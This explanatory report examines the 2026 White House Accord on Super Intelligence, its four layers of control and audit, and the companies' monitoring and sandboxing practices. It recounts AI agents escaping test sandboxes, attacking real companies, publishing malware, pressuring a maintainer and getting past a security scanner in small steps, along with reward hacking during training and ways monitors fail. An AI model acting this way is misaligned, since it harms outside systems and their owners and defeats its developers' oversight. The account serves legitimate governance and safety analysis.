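# The four layers of control and audit in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

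## What the accord says, who signed it and what is due when

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a one-page voluntary agreement on how companies that build the most capable AI models should check that those models are safe. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises four layers of checks: controls inside the company, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The original text set no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines, which are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

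In the accord, "Super Intelligence" means AI, so the accord applies to models that the companies are training and selling now. AI researchers generally use the word for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. On the day of the signing, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred substitute.

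### The signing

Seven people signed the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists them as Trump, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so White House statements from December name SpaceX instead. Nvidia differs from the other companies in that its main business is the chips on which they train their models. How much the accord requires of Nvidia depends on whether any of its own models count as frontier models, and the text has no definition that would settle this.

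Before the meeting, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had gone rogue in several high-profile incidents, and some of the chief executives had since called for a slowdown in development. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology and reports opposition from both parties to new data centers. The White House had already hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Even so, Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and the vice president spoke in favor of working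 with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The draft came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation that Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text.

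This origin partly explains what the accord contains. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, and no clause limits the pace of training or sets a condition for releasing a model. Rival companies also had to agree on the wording within about a week. Zuckerberg described the result as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Amodei, who had argued for a slowdown, also signed but said that the mechanism for addressing the risks "is still under discussion". Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, drawing on Reuters, also quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution".

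Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, Stan reported, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch. Neither company has promised any of the four layers, and the December deadlines do not apply to them. Microsoft is unlikely to have declined out of indifference to the subject. Two weeks after the lunch, its president, Brad Smith, urged industry and governments to "act with urgency" on "real and effective safety standards", according to AFP's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026). Microsoft may have found the accord too weak, but his statement also fits several more ordinary explanations, so the company's reason is unclear.

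### Four terms

The accord contains no definitions, and four of its ideas need one before the clauses make sense.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. "General" means that a single model can write, program and answer questions across many fields, whereas older systems did one job. Some laws define frontier models by a number, such as the amount of computation used in training. The accord has no such number, so each signatory decides which of its models the promises cover. The models that qualify also change over time, because a frontier model this year may be ordinary next year.

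*Alignment* is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including staying within the limits they give it. Capability is what the model is able to do. A capable model may be able to find a security flaw in a bank's software, but whether it looks for one when a user has only asked it to tidy a spreadsheet depends on its alignment. Testers measure capability by pushing a model to do the most it can, while to measure alignment they need to learn how it behaves without that pressure.

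An *internal control* is a standing measure inside a company that prevents, detects or corrects a specified failure. In accounting, a typical control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also send it. An AI company can prevent a failure by cutting off a model's internet access during a dangerous test, detect one with software that scans the model's actions and alerts staff, and correct one with a written procedure for shutting the model down and repairing the fault. A single test before launch may produce useful evidence, but it is not a standing measure unless the company has to repeat it.

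An *audit* checks a company's controls against stated criteria and ends in an opinion on whether the company meets them. The accord also allows for an external *evaluator*, who tests models or safeguards directly, with or without fixed criteria. A company could pass either check and fail the other. Suppose it has a monitor that watches its models for attempts to break into other computers. An auditor would check whether the monitor ran on every training job and whether staff answered its alerts within the time company policy allows. An evaluator would try to get a model past the monitor.

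### The text, clause by clause

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, late on the day of the signing. Two Indian outlets carried a report by the news agency ANI that summarizes the accord in order. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) covers every clause, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes more of the original wording. ANI's paraphrase often uses verbs such as "must" and "mandates", which make the accord sound like a statute, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes it as a pledge phrased in terms of "believe" and "should".

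The accord opens with the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the trust of the public and its customers as it does so. The opening statement does not make any company responsible for another's models, and it assigns no duty to the government. The signatories also say that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have robust processes for resolving issues promptly. The four layers describe those processes.

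**Internal controls.** Each company is to put in place robust internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", both during training and once a model is in use. The controls therefore cover models that the company has not released and may never release. The clause gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, and the words "areas like" leave the list open. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This goes further than the commitment on the other dangers, which the company promises only to monitor. The clause does not name a level of capability at which a company has to act.

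**The internal team.** Each company is to "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as they should. The team must also ensure the remediation of any issues, which means fixing faults that checks have found and confirming that the fixes work. It therefore examines the models only indirectly, through their controls. "Empower" suggests that the team should have some authority over the people who run the controls, but the accord does not specify what kind of authority, how large the team should be or whom it should report to day to day.

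**The external auditor or evaluator.** Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. "Partner with" is an odd way to describe hiring someone who should keep a distance from the company. The internal team has to assess the same thing, but its clause also includes remediation. The external auditor's clause does not, which leaves the company to fix any problems. The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the morning after the signing.

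**The board committee.** Last, each company is to choose an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee supervises the staff who run the controls as well as the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and all of them report to it. If a company follows the wording closely, directors will receive the external auditor's findings from the auditor and will not have to rely on a summary by the chief executive. Like the internal team, the committee also has to ensure that the company remediates any issues.

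The accord follows the layers with a statement of purpose, in which the signatories declare that the four layers together will give the public, customers and the companies themselves confidence that the technology "is operating as intended". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said nearly the same outside the White House, where he described the idea as giving people "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend". The intentions are the company's own, so a model that does exactly what its maker wants meets this standard even if others object to what the maker wants. The clauses on the layers send reports to the board committee and contain no promise to publish them, although the public is among those who are supposed to gain confidence.

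**Regular meetings.** The companies agree to meet regularly to formulate updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This is the only clause that goes beyond the individual company. It matters because the accord has no technical standards of its own, and these meetings are its only route to common ones. The accord doesn't specify how often the companies must meet or provide for auditors, outside researchers or the government to attend.

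In the accord's closing passage, the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" at some later point, through legislation or regulation. The sentence does not specify whether Congress, a federal agency or the states would do this, and "may" commits nobody to supporting a bill. The signatories then say they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not they are required to. The accord sets no penalties, and in September it had no timetable.

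### The Super Intelligence Force and the first dates

At the signing, Trump said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. It was to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It began work with a 120-day deadline, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

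The force met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, to discuss how they would carry out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the government officials who attended: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the force; its vice chairs Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson; and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office. The White House published the results on X that evening.

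Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's first report, which referred to deadlines for four goals. The White House statement has five commitments because it sets two dates for the internal controls, one for a plan and one for minimum standards. The last column of the table uses the White House's verbs, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces from Reuters.

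| Due | Commitment | Layer | Firm or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team | Firm ("agreed to") |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | External auditor | Firm ("agreed to") |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls | Firm ("agreed to") |
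| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls | Firm ("committed to") |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | Board committee | Aim ("will aim to") |

The pledges are voluntary, so "firm" describes only the wording. The difference in verbs is probably deliberate. A chief executive can hire an auditor or set up a team on their own authority, but can't order independent directors to meet, and a company without a suitable committee has to create one first. Because the accord uses the softer verb for this meeting, a signatory whose committee first meets in February will have missed a target but won't have broken a promise.

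Most of the firm commitments are to start something. By the end of December, each company must have formed a team, hired an auditor and announced a plan, and it could meet the auditor requirement just by signing a contract. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan notes. Only the minimum standards for controls must be in operation by a set date, and these are "internal" standards, which each company writes for itself. The accord also sets no date for its promise to develop shared standards in regular meetings.

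An audit needs criteria, but the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to exist. An auditor who starts work in January may have to wait for the standards, help decide what they should be, or check the company against something else in the meantime. If the board committee meets by 31 January, it may also have to review compliance before any external auditor has reported, and so rely on what the company's own staff tell it.

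The December statement also differs from the accord's September wording in ways that could matter. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the statement mentions only an auditor. A company that hires a specialist testing group to attack its models would therefore satisfy the accord, but it is less certain that it would satisfy the statement. Under the accord, the outsider was to assess whether controls work, whereas the statement has both the outsider and the internal team "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous observation of the models themselves. The press statement is short and may have been meant only as a summary, so it would be unwise to read too much into these differences. Still, a company deciding in December whom to hire, and for what, could choose between two descriptions of the role and adopt the less demanding reading of either.

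## The first layer: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave

Under the accord's clause on internal controls, companies have to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use, and keep them out of other systems. These tasks need different methods. The promise about other systems follows disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

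Companies control their models mainly by testing them before release, using software to monitor them as they act, and cutting dangerous tests off from the internet.

### Capability tests and thresholds

For a capability test, the company first sets a threshold by describing an ability that would change the level of risk. Its testers then build tasks that stand in for that ability, run the model on them many times and compare the results with the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

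The usual cybersecurity test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a made-up company's network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started with a set of 40 such challenges in February 2025 and later added tests of whether a model can find new security flaws. For these tests, Anthropic switches off the filters that normally stop customers from using the model to hack, because they would hide what the model can do. Most of the break-ins described below began with a model that had been told to attack while its safeguards were reduced in this way.

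Testers can't measure biological or chemical danger as directly, because nobody will let a model help make a weapon as a test. They rely on substitutes, such as questions that only specialists can answer, or trials that compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without the model. A company has to rely more on inference to judge the danger from these results than from a successful break-in.

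The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them.

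On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive a Critical rating, which was for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without someone directing each step. By mid-November, two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to a headline summary beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

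Words like "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgment, so a test score alone can't settle whether a model has reached the threshold. Companies can also change the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. OpenAI might have good reason to replace rules from early 2025, but a company in that position could also loosen its rules, and outsiders would have to compare the two versions to find out.

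### Alignment tests

To test alignment, researchers put a model in a situation where the easiest way to finish its task is to do something it shouldn't. For example, they might give it an exercise it can't solve without leaving the test network. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model misbehaves. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

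Anthropic used further methods in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In resampling, researchers edit the evidence shown to the model, restart a recorded run from a chosen point, and see whether the model acts differently. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that its stated reasoning is misleading, although this gave Anthropic only weak evidence. None of these methods produces a single score comparable to the number of flags captured.

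The most serious failure of alignment is loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this risk as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's controls, so a company can treat an incident as loss of control without waiting for a catastrophe.

During training, the aim is to avoid teaching the model to misbehave. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after staff noticed signs of reward hacking, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had been writing notes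 to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults.

Anthropic also tested whether such faults matter by training a model on 80 tasks that a model could cheat on or had already cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that checking training tasks is itself an alignment control, though the faults were far more concentrated than in a normal training run. The checks also depend on human reviewers, who Anthropic found had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty tasks in use too long.

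### Monitoring agents at work

Tests cover only situations the testers thought of, so companies also watch what their models do in practice. An agent works by issuing commands, for example to open a file or contact a website. A live monitor, which is often another AI model, reads each command before it runs and can block it, end the task and alert staff. An offline monitor reads the records afterward, which is too late to prevent anything in that run but lets it use the whole run to judge what the agent did.

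After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Before then, the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward.

A monitor that judges commands one at a time can miss what they accomplish together. OpenAI discovered this when its staff were using a new model built for long tasks. The model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and it wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that the steps were meant to do this. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working toward.

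Monitoring on this scale is expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. The company told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so the money has to come from elsewhere in the business. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the accord does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives. A company under pressure could save a great deal by monitoring fewer tasks or using a cheaper monitor, and could still say that it monitors its models.

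### Isolation during training and testing

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without affecting anything outside. In August, for example, Anthropic drew up rules for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these rules, testers start with a sandbox that has no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model itself. They verify this setup before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

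The testers then check that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. They list the permitted targets and actions in the prompt. Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", in case someone has set up the sandbox incorrectly and left the connection open. The instruction would still apply, but the statement would be false and would give the model a reason to conclude that the internet it has found is part of the exercise.

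Some tests need internet access. For those, Anthropic and the testers have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

### What the companies have promised

Most signatories set out their thresholds in a public safety framework and describe their day-to-day controls elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed controls since July, and the table groups these controls by the tasks in the accord's clause.

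| Task in the clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor capabilities | Tests cyber abilities before release and uses the results to design safeguards | Rates models against High and Critical thresholds, which trigger safeguards |
| Monitor alignment in training | Reviews training tasks for faults before and during training; runs live monitors on higher-risk tasks | Monitors all activity by its frontier research models |
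| Monitor alignment in use | Monitors most internal use of frontier agents offline; runs live filters against cyber misuse on released models | Tests behavior before employees use a model; monitors all internal use that involves tools |
| Keep models out of other systems | Runs cyber tests without internet access by default; ends runs that try to escape | Trains without live internet access; pauses work automatically if a model gets online |

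The other four signatories have taken different approaches to the same tasks. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities and made a first attempt at levels for models that might undermine human control. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for alignment. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce.

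xAI chose numbers. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. Scores of this kind are easy to check, but the first one measures how often a model refuses to help, which is a different matter from what it is able to do. Nvidia's 2025 framework rates a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. All four texts are older than the incidents of summer 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so any of the four may now promise more.

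### Models that entered outside systems in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. The company had reduced their safeguards for a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI needed further barriers behind the sandbox, or a monitor able to stop the models as they broke out. A rule requiring a sandbox for dangerous tests would not have prevented the escape, because OpenAI was already using one.

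The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

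Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the intended target and found the real company online. It extracted credentials, gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. The model recognized in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented this incident, even with the internet connection open.

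Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. To open an account, it first tried to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.

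Clearer instructions might not have been enough. In replays, the model still took offensive actions when Anthropic made it more obvious that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's new offline monitor, which reads the chain of thought, would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior and that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked it.

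An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one, and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign, but in most later replays the model continued its attack. Counting the model's restraint as a control here would be unwise. The live monitors and the Fable 5 filters would have stopped this attack too.

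An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others. A working way to abandon the exercise might have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's first search missed the incident, and staff found it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no other incident as serious.

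Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that judgment in September after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% figure may not reflect how they would behave in real systems.

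Isolating a model from the internet is no remedy when its testers deliberately give it access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did this with Mythos 5 for a cybersecurity test in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Only better alignment or a monitor that could stop the run would have helped.

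In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mascellino describes it as one of the cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. If so, cutting the environment off from the internet would have prevented the breach, and a live monitor might have stopped the agent at the portal. Neither control would have shortened the delay in telling the government, which depends on how quickly a company looks into an alert and whom it has to notify. The accord's clause on internal controls does not require companies to notify the owner of a system when a model enters it.

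There may be many more escapes than these. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses and its November measures

OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models twice since the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The barrier had failed again two months after the company learned how serious such a failure could be, but this time its monitors caught it. The second pause was still in force when Brockman signed the accord.

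Before resuming, OpenAI moved its frontier training and testing to offline environments and assigned its strongest models to attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These results are uncomfortable for a company that depends on isolation, but human testers could easily have missed such flaws.

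On 18 November, OpenAI described the whole system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use. During research, OpenAI trains the model without live internet access and monitors everything it does. If the model gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

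A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. If Control Room fails, frontier research models' output also stops, so a technical fault can't leave them running unsupervised. The 35 seconds begin with the instruction, not with the model's first harmful act, so a fast halt helps only if monitors also detect trouble quickly. In Anthropic's test runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours, nobody intervened because nobody had noticed a problem.

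The ban on live internet access also ends with the research stage. Before employees use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. After that, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, EconoTimes reported. This review may matter more than the one before public release, because after it the model works without the strongest barrier for the first time.

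OpenAI wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't cause harm outside the sandbox. The company would split this into smaller claims, for instance that no route to the internet is open and that a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and give evidence for each. The configuration error in September would have disproved the first of these smaller claims, but writing it down in advance would at least have obliged someone to look for open routes before training began.

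OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Safety cases were among OpenAI's measures by November, but seven weeks is a short time to solve that problem. For now, a safety case from an AI company is probably most useful as a list of claims that others can try to refute.

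### What the clause leaves open

Two of Anthropic's four incidents involved unreleased models, one an early version and the other an internal research model. The clause should apply to such models, but without a definition of a frontier model, a company could decide that an early version is not yet capable enough to count. It could also leave out a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. The clause also does not mention tests that a partner runs on its own computers, and all four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that a partner had built. Anthropic concluded that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

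The duty to monitor capabilities sets no threshold at which a company must act. OpenAI's own framework requires it to add safeguards during development when a model reaches Critical, but a signatory with no such rule could record the same result, change nothing and still meet the duty. The clause also introduces its examples of dangers with the word "like", which allows a company to include loss of control or large-scale manipulation without requiring it to.

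It is unclear whose intention determines whether a result is "unintended". Anthropic did not intend Opus 4.7 to attack a real company, but it had instructed the model to break into a company of that name and had set no limits on where to look. If only the developer's private intention matters, almost any embarrassing result is unintended, but if the written instructions matter, a company can reduce its violations by writing vague ones. The White House's December statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it from Reuters, uses "unexpected" where the accord uses "unintended". This could be a looser standard, because after a summer of break-ins another one would not be wholly unexpected. The simplest remedy would be to list the permitted systems before each task and treat access to any other as a violation, as Anthropic now asks of its testers.

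The clause describes the controls as "robust" but doesn't specify how well they have to work. Anthropic's filters for autonomous coding would have blocked two of its three main incidents, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is robust. OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. The minimum standards due by 31 January could define the word more precisely by stating, for example, what share of staged escape attempts a live monitor must stop and how many false alarms are acceptable. Each company writes its own standards, so a monitor that passes at one signatory could fail at another.

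## The second layer: an internal team that checks the controls

Under the accord's second layer, an internal team makes sure that the company's controls work and that someone fixes the faults it finds. The engineers who run a monitor or a sandbox should test it too, and will often be the first to notice when it breaks. But they tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they built it, and a failed test can delay a launch their managers are waiting for. People also get used to their own alarms. Anthropic's reviewers, for instance, sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks. Colleagues who didn't build the control and aren't responsible for the launch are more likely to ask whether the alarm was right.

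### The Three Lines Model

Banks and other large companies have long separated running a control from checking it. The best-known version is the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, introduced it in 2020 to replace its older "three lines of defense" model.

The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product. They are responsible for its risks and run most of the controls. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as security or compliance, who advise those people, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of everyone else and gives the board its own opinion. Managers direct the first two lines, but internal audit answers to the board and takes no part in the work it examines.

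The accord's four layers do not match these lines one for one.

| Layer of the accord | Closest role in the model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who build and release models, helped by security and safety specialists | The accord describes measures and does not specify who runs them |
| Internal team | Internal audit or specialist oversight | The team must ensure repairs, which the model leaves to managers |
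| External auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, which is not one of the three lines | An evaluator may test models directly instead of the company's controls |
| Board committee | The governing body | A committee has only the powers that the full board gives it |

The internal team is the hardest layer to classify. The accord's clause on the board committee mentions internal auditors, so the team may have been intended as internal audit. But the December statement has the team "monitor model safety", which is closer to the work of a safety department. A company could therefore rename its existing safety staff the internal team. They would monitor the models, but nobody inside the company would check their work.

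The duty to ensure remediation adds to the difficulty. Internal auditors normally recommend a repair and follow it up, while managers decide how to make it and do the work. If the team rewrote a faulty monitor itself, it would be checking its own code the next time. The sensible reading is that the team makes sure someone else repairs the monitor. Where auditors take on managers' duties, a qualified outsider should check those areas under the Institute's model. At a signatory, that would mean more work for the external auditor.

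Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, applied the model to AI developers in his 2023 paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He argued that it could expose risks that no department covers, make existing practices more effective and help directors oversee management. His later paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* argues for the third line, internal audit, because without it directors may not have an accurate picture of the risks or of how well the company manages them. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that they slow work down, that senior managers can capture them and that they are useful only if they are good at spotting bad practice.

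Banks had internal controls organized into three lines of defense before the financial crisis. In its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that this system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who were making money. An AI company can set up the same structure by 31 December, but it will need longer to give its auditors enough status to challenge their colleagues.

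### Listing the controls and testing them

The team's first task is to list the controls. It does this better by starting from the failures the company wants to avoid, such as a model reaching the internet during a cybersecurity test, and looking for the control that should stop each one. If it only asks each department what controls it has, it will miss the ones that nobody built. The list should show who runs each control, which models and computers it covers, and what records it leaves. It should include tests that partners run for the company, since a partner had built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

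Next, the team checks whether each control is well designed, meaning that it would stop the failure if it worked exactly as described. The team can judge much of this by reading the procedure and following one case through it from start to finish. OpenAI's earlier monitor had a design flaw. Because it judged an agent's steps one at a time, it could miss violations spread over several steps even when it worked as intended.

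The team then tests whether the control operates, meaning that it works in practice as designed throughout the period under review. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's incidents was a fault of operation, so someone who read only the plan for the sandboxes would have found nothing wrong. It makes sense to test design first, because there is little point in checking whether an ineffective control ran consistently.

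According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If they are right, an internal team that relied on written policies could vouch for controls that had never been deployed.

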